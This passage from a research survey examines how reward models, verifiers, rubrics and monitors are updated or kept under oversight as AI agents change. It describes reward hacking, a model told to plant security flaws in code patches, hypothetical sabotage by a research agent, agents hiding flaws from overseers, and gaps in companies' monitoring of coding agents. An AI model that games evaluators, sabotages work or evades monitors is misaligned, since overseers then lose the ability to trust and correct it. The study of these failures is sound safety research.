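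Suppose the best answers are 200 words long, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. From comparisons of 100-word answers, it learns that longer is better, and a full round of optimisation takes the policy to 400 words. From comparisons at that length, it learns that shorter is better, and the next round takes the policy back to 100. Extra labels in each round would not end the swings. Retraining after every ten-word change would keep the policy close to 200 words, and if the reward model could learn that 200 is best, the policy would settle there. A larger update budget allows more frequent retraining, which can make up for some of what the reward model cannot represent.

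Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make matters worse. They model the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's outputs. A change in the policy therefore affects both the reward under the current reward model and what the reward model will learn next. Ordinary training accounts only for the first effect.

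In a simplified form of their mathematics, the missing part changes the reward for an output from r to r − s(r − U). Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true value, and s is a positive number that is larger when retraining on the output would change its score more. If r = 8, U = 5 and s = 0.5, the corrected reward is 6.5. The correction lowers the reward for outputs that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates. Without it, the policy shifts towards overrated outputs, which then make up the next round's training data. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that retraining on such data can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. In their experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, since such a model may have to misjudge other outputs to fit the newest ones.

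They tested the idea on a small neural network that learned from a store of 50 recent samples. Under ordinary retraining, the policy approached the best output and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached that output and stayed there. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 iterations and had another model compare the resulting answers to 817 questions. The model trained with the correction won 440 comparisons and lost 256 against the one trained without it. However, that correction was computed using the simulated true preferences. A version that didn't use them won only 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties.

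These results are compatible with those of Wolf and colleagues because the training setups differed. The language experiment retrained only the reward model's final layer, and the small network was trained only on recent samples. Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy each round, and their best method kept every label. Retraining seems to work when the evaluator has enough capacity and is still trained on old cases, and it can fail when the evaluator lacks both.

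In both studies, the labels were correct by definition, whereas human labels can be wrong. The human evaluators tested by Wen, Zhong and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after the agent was trained against a proxy, and if the reward model had been retrained in rounds, those mistakes would have entered its training data. New labels correct errors a reward model makes when it extrapolates badly from old cases, but they can't correct the labellers' own mistaken beliefs.

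### A proof checker that labels its own training data

Retraining does not always require new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. In their experiments, the policy reached a higher final reward than with the standard method, which stagnated. But reweighting only changes how much each existing answer counts, so it cannot add an exploit that the original policy never wrote.

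New cases therefore need new judgements, and human judgements become slower and more expensive as an agent's work becomes more advanced. Debate gives the judge a rival system's objections instead of updating the judge. Another option is to have the evaluator label the new cases itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

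A proof has to be read step by step, and many theorems have no numerical answer to compare. The team had a language model write proofs for 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, and mathematical experts graded a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The team then trained another language model, the verifier, to list a proof's flaws and grade it. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was one minus the difference between its grade and the experts' grade.

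Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if it invented the flaws. Experts therefore rated the verifier's criticisms, and the team used their ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct grade with invented reasons earned little.

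On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. But the rating came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise it, so it is a proxy score and some of the rise could be over-optimisation. A model that checks criticisms is also subject to agent-made distribution shift, because the criticisms change as the model writing them learns. For this reason, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates such a model at every training iteration before using it to score new criticisms.

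The team alternated between training the verifier and training a prover. The prover started from the verifier's parameters and learned to write proofs that the verifier graded highly, and to assess each proof honestly. As it improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single reading. The next verifier most needed to learn from these proofs, which were also the hardest for people to label.

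At first, experts labelled them with the help of several machine-written criticisms per proof. The team then automated the process:

1. The verifier reads each proof many times and writes independent criticisms.
2. The meta-verifier checks each criticism that reports a problem several times, and the criticism stands if a majority of the checks support it.
3. If enough supported criticisms agree on the lowest grade given, the proof receives that grade.
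4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof receives 1.
5. The team discards any remaining proof or sends it to an expert.

The method uses repeated reading to find more flaws, and it relies on reported flaws being easier to check than to find. It replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training iterations, but people had written the grading rules, graded the initial proofs, rated the initial criticisms and labelled proofs in earlier iterations. Shao, Luo and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgements, but they give no figure.

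Experts also graded the finished system's work on three competitions. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, whereas the best human score was 90. It needed a great deal of computation, because it began each problem with 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each proof, 4,096 criticisms in total, and then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

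These expert grades are the best evidence that the verifier kept up with the prover, because a prover trained to exploit a poor verifier would not have solved 20 of 24 competition problems. The fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings. The system's own verifier graded a comparison with rival models on 91 in-house problems and a test of repeated refinement on 31 olympiad-style problems, so those results are less independent.

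### Scoring criteria that change during training

Developers can also revise an evaluator without changing its parameters by changing its rubric, the list of criteria it uses to score answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for information and writes long reports with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, and a smaller language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the reports with its parameters fixed.

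Before training, GPT-4.1 used web search results to write initial criteria for each question, and these stayed in use throughout. At each training step, it read the agent's latest reports on the question and the existing criteria, then proposed new ones. Some rewarded useful information that only some reports contained. Others penalised bad habits, such as copying search results word for word to raise the score for citation accuracy. To limit costs, the team kept only the added criteria on which the reports' scores differed most.

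Criteria need replacing even if nobody exploits them. In *RARE* (2026), which applies a similar method to writing video scripts, more and more of the initial criteria gave full marks to all eight scripts in a group as training continued. Such criteria no longer help to tell better scripts from worse ones. DR Tulu's method drops an added criterion when every report gets the same score on it, but this can remove criteria that still matter. A criterion that every report satisfies may describe something essential, and one that every report fails may describe an exploit that they all use. Once dropped, either criterion is lost unless the model that writes the criteria proposes it again.

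Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. People had written or checked the benchmarks' criteria, so the test did not depend on GPT-4.1's judgement alone. But the gain reflects everything the agent learned through reinforcement learning, and how much of it came from changing the rubrics is unknown. *RARE* isolates the effect of one revision by training two copies of the same policy for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the revised one. The revised rubric gave better results.

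In *MetaRubric* (2026), training changed between 29.8% and 60.6% of the rubric's criteria, depending on the task. Its results suggest that the order of revisions matters as well as the final rubric, because requirements added late may teach the policy something different if they apply from the start. A perfect rubric written in advance might therefore be less useful for training than one that is revised to address the policy's current mistakes. Revision also takes more queries to the judge. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, makes about 80 per step, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric.

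### What machine-made updates miss

Automatic labelling uses more computation to check each case more times, but this helps only with flaws that the verifier has some chance of detecting. If a single reading has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is 0.8^64, or less than one in a million. But if the verifier can never detect a certain kind of flaw, more readings won't help, and a proof with that flaw will enter the training data with a grade of 1.

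A few such flaws can do considerable damage on hard problems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new proofs are correct and that the verifier can't recognise 5% of the 900 flawed ones. Even if it catches all the other flawed proofs and never rejects a correct one, it will give 45 flawed proofs the top grade. Its labels will be 95.5% accurate overall, but 31% of the proofs it labels as correct will be flawed. If half the proofs had been correct instead, only about 5% of those it labelled as correct would be flawed. The next verifier is trained on these labels, and the next prover is trained to write proofs that this verifier accepts. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the prover also started from the verifier's parameters, so it may miss the same flaws.

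Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested directly whether machine-made data can repair an exploited evaluator. They trained language models on creative writing and on replies to patients in counselling. With a frozen reward model, the usual decline appeared and the outputs became formulaic. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

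The proposed remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for recurring faults that the reward model appears to reward, and adds at most one new fault to a list to be penalised. A smaller model then checks every output for the faults on the list. The table gives average scores on an external benchmark for each task, used as a stand-in for true quality.

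| Task | Evaluator | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Reward model with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Frozen reward model | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | Reward model with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and greatly reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. They were also added only after problems had appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as fast as before until a penalty explicitly covered it.

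Baldo and colleagues then used these findings to retrain the counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 machine-made comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. Each new comparison paired a reply free of the listed habits with a reply that showed at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new.

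The method of building the comparisons may be partly responsible. A reply counted as the better one only if it had none of the known bad habits and scored in the old reward model's top quarter. A reply with an exploit that nobody had listed could easily meet both conditions, and the new reward model would then learn to prefer it. The update removed the listed flaws but still relied on the old reward model's judgement for everything else.

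Inspecting only 32 outputs also makes Dynalize more likely to catch common habits than rare ones. It draws two outputs from each of 16 prompts and keeps a proposed penalty only if the habit appears under at least two prompts. If each output shows a habit independently of the others, a habit that occurs in 10% of outputs has about an 84% chance of meeting this condition at a given inspection, and one that occurs in 1% has about a 4% chance. The method is therefore well suited to verbal tics, which do harm by spreading, but poorly suited to rare, dangerous advice, which could do harm the first time it appears.

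The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that evaluators built purely from a model's own reward signals often fail to become reliable, and concludes that developers still need external human preference data. Automated updates have worked best when they relied partly on information from outside the training loop. DeepSeek's verifier began with expert grades, and DR Tulu's criteria drew on documents that the agent might not have found.

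Developers could measure how many errors the automatic labels pass on by having experts carefully reread only a sample of the proofs that the pipeline graded as correct. If 3% of such proofs were flawed, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed proof. The experts would still have to recognise the flaw, which becomes harder as the prover improves.

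## A learner that may ask its supervisor for help a limited number of times

When developers retrain an evaluator in rounds, they or an automated pipeline choose which cases to check. An agent can also choose them itself, by asking a supervisor what to do whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation. The supervisor answers before the agent acts, which can prevent a mistake that later retraining could not undo. The query budget is the number of questions the supervisor has time to answer.

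### Copying an expert who is always available

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. The simplest method is to record the expert at work and train the agent to predict what the expert did in each situation, or state. Suppose the trained agent errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* puts the worst case at about T²ε mistakes over T steps, because a single mistake can take the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has no training and may go wrong at every remaining step. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the worst case is about 10 mistakes, compared with about Tε = 0.1 if the agent stayed in states the expert visits.

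The paper's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Developers record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. They let that policy act, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action.
3. They add these labels to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to the second step.

If the agent errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound follows from handing the task from the expert to the agent one step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds cost only if the two would act differently, which happens with probability ε on average, and it then adds at most u.

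If the expert can recover from any error within three steps, u is about 3, and the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. But if one wrong action can ruin all the remaining steps, u can be as large as T, which brings the limit back to T²ε. Labelling the states the agent reaches therefore helps only to the extent that the expert could recover from the agent's mistakes.

The researchers tested DAgger in two video games. In a racing game, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space. An agent trained only to copy the human did not improve with more recordings, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained only on recordings of the planner often got stuck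 against obstacles, while the agent trained with DAgger reached that position during training and learned to get out of it.

DAgger did not need to limit its questions to the expert. The expert labelled about 1,000 states in each round of the racing game and 5,000 in each round of Super Mario Bros., for totals of about 20,000 and 100,000 over 20 rounds. Mistakes also did little harm, since the racing game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall.

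### When every step carries a chance of catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues removed both of these advantages. In their model, the agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it which action the mentor would take. Each action has a payoff, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor's policy represents full-information evaluation.

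Because the payoffs multiply, the chance of catastrophe can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose that each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and that the agent makes √T mistakes in T steps. Over 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes, and over a million steps it makes 1,000. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe also falls, from 37% to about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in a longer run. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

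An agent that cannot try an action safely needs another way to learn about it. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that advice for one input carries over to similar inputs. If the agent reuses the mentor's answer for an earlier input, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's choice for the current input by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The constant L limits how quickly advice can become less useful as inputs grow less similar. For example, advice about driving at 50 km/h should be nearly as good at 51 km/h, but it may be dangerous at 120 km/h.

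Even with this assumption, the general problem is unsolvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps fails on some tasks. On these tasks the mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all beforehand.

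The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the safe action varies arbitrarily from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about any other. The other action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges, so payoffs change gradually, as local generalisation requires.

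Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them. A wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

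The hard tasks have more sections than the agent has questions, but fewer than it has steps. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one and be safe. With a million, local generalisation would limit the risk of each wrong guess to 1 in 2 million, so the agent would have at least a 61% chance of survival even if it always guessed wrong. As long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, a hard task exists for any long enough run.

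### How predictable the mentor has to be

The agent can manage with fewer questions if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class of policies. Learning theorists commonly measure how varied such a class is by its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) or its Littlestone dimension (named after Nick Littlestone).

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Suppose a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a fixed threshold that the agent doesn't know. For a single obstacle 10 metres away, some thresholds lead to braking and others don't, so both answers are possible. For obstacles at 10 and 20 metres, no threshold leads to braking at 20 but not at 10, so this class has a VC dimension of 1. A mentor who acts only when a reading lies between two unknown limits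 belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 2. In the task with 10,000 sections, every combination of safe actions is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000.

The Littlestone dimension describes a harder game, in which an opponent picks each input after seeing the agent's earlier answers. The opponent names a distance, the agent predicts whether the mentor would brake, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. At least one threshold must always fit all the opponent's declarations. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner. In the braking example, the opponent can start at the middle of the range and keep halving the part that remains, so the dimension is infinite. If the threshold had only 1,000 possible settings, the opponent could force at most nine mistakes.

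The halving trick requires ever more exact inputs. A condition called smoothness prevents it by making the environment choose a probability distribution over inputs instead of an exact input. Under that distribution, no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw. With σ = 0.1, for example, a region that covers 1% of the possible inputs can come up at most 10% of the time.

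Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed if the mentor's class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Their algorithm has two parts:

- **Learning the policy:** The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and normally follows one that it draws at random according to the weights. At random steps it asks the mentor, then reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
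- **Recognising unfamiliar inputs:** Before acting, the agent looks in its record for the most similar input on which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If even that input is too different, it asks.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits the harm each departure can do. Suppose the agent brakes when the mentor would have driven on. It does so only if the mentor once braked in a very similar situation, so, by local generalisation, braking here cannot be much more dangerous than driving on.

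If each input consists of n numbers and d is the relevant dimension of the policy class, regret grows no faster than (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), multiplied by a term that depends on d, σ and the range of the inputs. The table gives only the powers of T for a million steps, so it shows how the limits change with n but does not forecast regret or the number of questions.

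| Numbers per input (n) | Regret term | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers per input, the share in the last column would fall to 10% only after 10^42 steps. These figures are upper limits, and an actual task may need far fewer questions. But describing a robot's surroundings or a software project would normally take many more than ten numbers, so the theorem gives no practical assurance that a small query budget is enough.

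The agent in this model also differs from a policy trained against a reward model because it tries to act as the mentor would and receives no score to maximise. It therefore has no reason to search for the mentor's errors. The trade-off is that the agent is guaranteed only to be almost as safe as the mentor.

### When the agent's actions choose its next question

In this model, the inputs may depend on the agent's earlier actions, so the agent can cause distribution shift. However, regret compares the agent's actions with what the mentor would have done on the same inputs. Suppose an agent drives onto a frozen lake, a move that is harmless in itself, and then drives as carefully as anyone could on ice. Its regret is zero, even though the mentor would never have gone onto the lake.

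*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and make separate runs, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. The agent on the ice now has to match a mentor who stayed on the road. Nobody resets the agent, some actions are irreversible, and the number of possible states is infinite. No learner could guarantee low regret here without outside help, because one untried action might lead to high reward forever and another to low reward forever.

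Their agent's average regret per step and its rate of questions both approach zero under the same kinds of conditions as before. The proof turns an easy problem into the hard one in three stages:

1. **From constant to occasional answers:** They begin with a learner that makes few mistakes if it sees the mentor's action at every step. They then ask the mentor at only k randomly chosen steps on average and train the learner on those alone, which multiplies the limit on its mistakes by about T/k.
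2. **From few mistakes to little damage:** They add the check for unfamiliar states, so that each remaining mistake does little harm.
3. **From little damage to high reward:** They count as damage any change that a mistake makes to the probabilities of the next state. If the total damage is D, the agent's chance of being in any given group of states never differs from the mentor's by more than D. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from reaching worse states is at most D per step, or TD over the whole run.

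Suppose that each state is a single number, L is 1 and the run lasts a million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks about 31,600 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake does at most 0.001 of damage, so total damage is at most about 0.032. The agent then loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million points of reward. The third stage works only because the second pushes total damage towards zero. If total damage stayed at 0.5 however long the run, the limit on the loss would remain half the possible reward.

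This guarantee covers the shift that the agent causes, but the mentor may have to answer more questions as that shift grows. One term in the limit on questions is the distance between the most different states the agent meets, raised to the power n, where n is the number of values that describe each state. If n = 10 and the agent's actions double that distance, the term becomes about 1,000 times larger. With n = 10 and a million steps, the basic growth term for both questions and regret is already 53% of its maximum.

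Smoothness is also harder to satisfy when actions determine the next state. Deleting a file, for example, has one certain result, so all the probability falls on a single state. When most actions have certain results, the proof generally needs a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the simple braking rule has one only if its threshold has a limited number of settings.

The agent must also judge similarity correctly. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart. Their algorithm assumes a perfect measure, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has yet built such a detector. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent some initial data so that it would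 not have to learn everything by asking questions.

### Retraining when no single mistake matters much

If every mistake is small and repairable, the agent may not need to ask first. Alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes when only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period is much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, the agent may handle new cases badly until developers label them and retrain it, but the harm done in the meantime is small compared with everything at stake. Developers therefore don't have to foresee the new cases or make the agent handle them correctly the first time.

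The aim is to keep total regret over T decisions to about ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions between a mistake and the retraining that responds to it. For example, suppose a customer service agent can lose at most $20 on one reply and retraining takes effect after 100 replies. Then ρk is $2,000, and the regret limit is about $2 million over a million replies, or $2 a reply. Over 100 million replies, it falls to 20 cents a reply. If one reply could lose $10 million, the limit over a million replies would be $1 million a reply, which is too high to offer any reassurance.

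Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems in which the error has a single minimum. Neural networks do not meet that condition, so for them the limit is plausible but unproved. The argument also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training and that the evaluator judges the new cases correctly. If either assumption fails, serious harm could build up through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands.

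A proposal from 2025 uses this argument to justify deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate, a game in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who wins. The case rests on four claims:

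- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

Continued training during deployment supports the third claim. As the research progresses, the agent faces questions that were not in its original training, and new debates about those questions are meant to keep it honest. The fourth claim is necessary because a "mostly honest" agent may still give some false answers, and because retraining happens only after an error has occurred.

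Whether the fourth claim is true depends on what the agent can do. If it reports a false experimental result, a colleague can repeat the experiment, and a few such errors may only delay the project. If it can delete the only copy of a dataset or send confidential files outside the company, one error may do permanent harm. Suppose a new kind of irreversible error occurs once in 20,000 decisions and the agent makes 10,000 decisions before the first retraining can respond. The chance that the error happens before then is 39%. Better debates would improve the next version of the agent but could not undo the harm.

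Developers could make the claim more plausible by restricting the agent's permissions, keeping backups, and requiring approval for irreversible actions, as monitors of coding agents do when they block a command. The agent, or whoever sets the approval rules, would have to recognise irreversible actions in advance. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a perfect measure of similarity.

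### Adjusting caution after each failure

An overseer can also become more cautious after failures and less cautious after successes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this idea to control a stronger agent with weaker overseers. The agent proposes several actions, always including a safe baseline such as doing nothing or deferring to a person, and gives each a utility score. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's scores. The system carries out the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty, where λ sets the level of caution.

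After each step, the system observes a loss, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a safe one, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harmful actions that the developer is willing to accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harmful actions is one in 20. The update budget allows λ to change at every step, but the overseers stay fixed.

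The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Above some level of λ, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so the system always chooses the baseline and causes no further loss. Since λ cannot rise much beyond that level, harmful actions cannot exceed the target by more than a fixed number, however long the system runs. If that level is 3 and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.3, the excess is at most 3/0.3 + 1 = 11 harmful actions, which is 3.7 percentage points over 300 steps and 0.37 points over 3,000.

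Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, or proposed code changes, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most ambitious patch. The lowest-effort patch never had a planted flaw and served as the baseline. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call received the patch and four random files from the project, which is a tight query budget. The system learned the true loss after every choice, because the researchers knew which patches contained planted flaws.

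For comparison, the last column of the table shows how many issues one would expect to solve by choosing at random between the ambitious patch and the baseline, at the same rate of planted flaws.

| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
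| α = 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target, as the theorem predicts. But the method solved only slightly more issues than random choice would have, with a difference of fewer than four out of 300 in every row. The system seems to have met its targets mainly by falling back on the baseline often enough, much less because the overseers recognised the flawed patches. Staying close to the target is therefore weak evidence that the overseers understood the code. In a second experiment, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, even a single overseer kept the rate at 12.2% against a 10% target.

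The overseers appear to have been more useful in a text-based adventure game in which some choices are unethical. With a 15% target, the violation rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the average game reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0. Mixing unrestricted play with the baseline to get the same violation rate would have earned about 46, although rewards were uncertain by about eight points either way. The AI model that played the game also counted the violations, in separate calls, so the loss was a proxy for the true number of violations.

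Overman and Bayati also tested a sudden change in the cases by raising the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and returning it to 20% after 200. With a 5% target, flaws got through on 6.1% of issues in the middle period, compared with 18.2% for a voting method that adjusted its threshold to the same target. But the experimenters chose when the change happened, and the agent did not learn from the overseers' scores.

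The theorem holds for any sequence of states, including one that the agent creates to defeat the overseers. But the new cases an agent creates can still violate the theorem's assumptions, including that the system observes every loss. If an agent learns to hide flaws so well that the system notices only 40% of them, an observed flaw rate of 5% means a true rate of 12.5%. This error does not average out over time as random errors would, because it always understates the loss.

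The theorem also assumes that every state has a safe baseline. But an agent may create a state where even doing nothing is harmful, such as a half-finished change to a live database. The scoring in the adventure game avoided this problem by counting only violations beyond those of the least bad choice. An agent could therefore, like the driver on the frozen lake, enter a situation where every choice was bad and incur no loss for entering it.

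Finally, the overseers' scores must distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. If an agent learns to write harmful patches that score almost the same as the baseline, λ has to rise much further before the penalty outweighs the patches' utility. If the smallest penalty for a harmful patch fell to a hundredth of its former size, the safe level of λ in the example could rise from 3 to 300, and the limit on excess harmful actions would then rise from 11 to 1,001. The long-run rate would still eventually approach the target, but a coding agent might finish its work long before then.

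Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, since a 5% target allows 15 harmful actions in 300. A target of zero doesn't solve the problem. If λ starts at 0, up to ten harmful actions can occur before it reaches the safe level of 3. If λ starts at 3, the system prevents all harmful actions, but λ never falls, so the agent always takes the baseline action.

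## Monitoring coding agents whose behaviour changes with each model

Overman and Bayati's overseers scored each patch before the system chose one, but the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic use on their own coding agents mostly read transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. These agents write, edit and run software inside the company, sometimes for hours at a time. A monitor is a separate AI model that flags suspicious sessions for people to examine. More elaborate methods, such as debate, are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

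### What the companies review, and how soon

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the controls at a typical AI company from public documents. The team includes researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In their reconstruction, a monitor reads the agent's whole transcript, including its written reasoning, commands and results. Other models filter and summarise the flagged sessions, and a small team of people reads a minority of them in depth.

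| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by a monitor | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic | A sample |
| Delay | About 30 minutes | Review follows the end of the session |
| Human attention | About 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months | About 30 summaries read per week |

The figures in the last row measure different things, but both are small. OpenAI's escalations come to about 46 a week. The people who review escalations can examine only a limited number of cases, even if the AI monitor can make almost unlimited queries.

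Suppose a company runs 100,000 harmless sessions a week and its staff can read 30 summaries. If 5% of harmless sessions reached staff as false alarms, they would have 5,000 to read each week. To keep false alarms down to 30, the monitor and its filters would have to pass on no more than three harmless sessions in 10,000. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried simple monitors on 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. Given one run with reward hacking and one without, the best monitor would rate the first as more suspicious 96% of the time. That is a good result for known kinds of hacking, but it doesn't show how much hacking the monitor would catch if it could raise only three false alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions.

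The delay also matters because an agent that runs a command every ten seconds can run 180 of them in half an hour. Carlucci and colleagues assume that other controls cover actions that can't wait: a person usually approves commands that are not on an approved list, some agents work in restricted environments, and a person normally reviews code before it enters the shared codebase. But that reviewer may have to decide before the monitor's score arrives. An order to shut down an agent can also come too late, even if the monitor was right. If the agent's error can't be undone, a late verdict is useful only for handling later cases.

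Outsiders can't tell how much misbehaviour this system catches. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about such monitoring. Instead of full-information evaluation, both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts the company constructs to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and it doesn't report how many reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. Employees probably notice the most obvious cases, which would also be the easiest for a monitor to catch, so this is weaker evidence than if they had flagged a random sample of all misbehaviour.

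### The day a new model arrives

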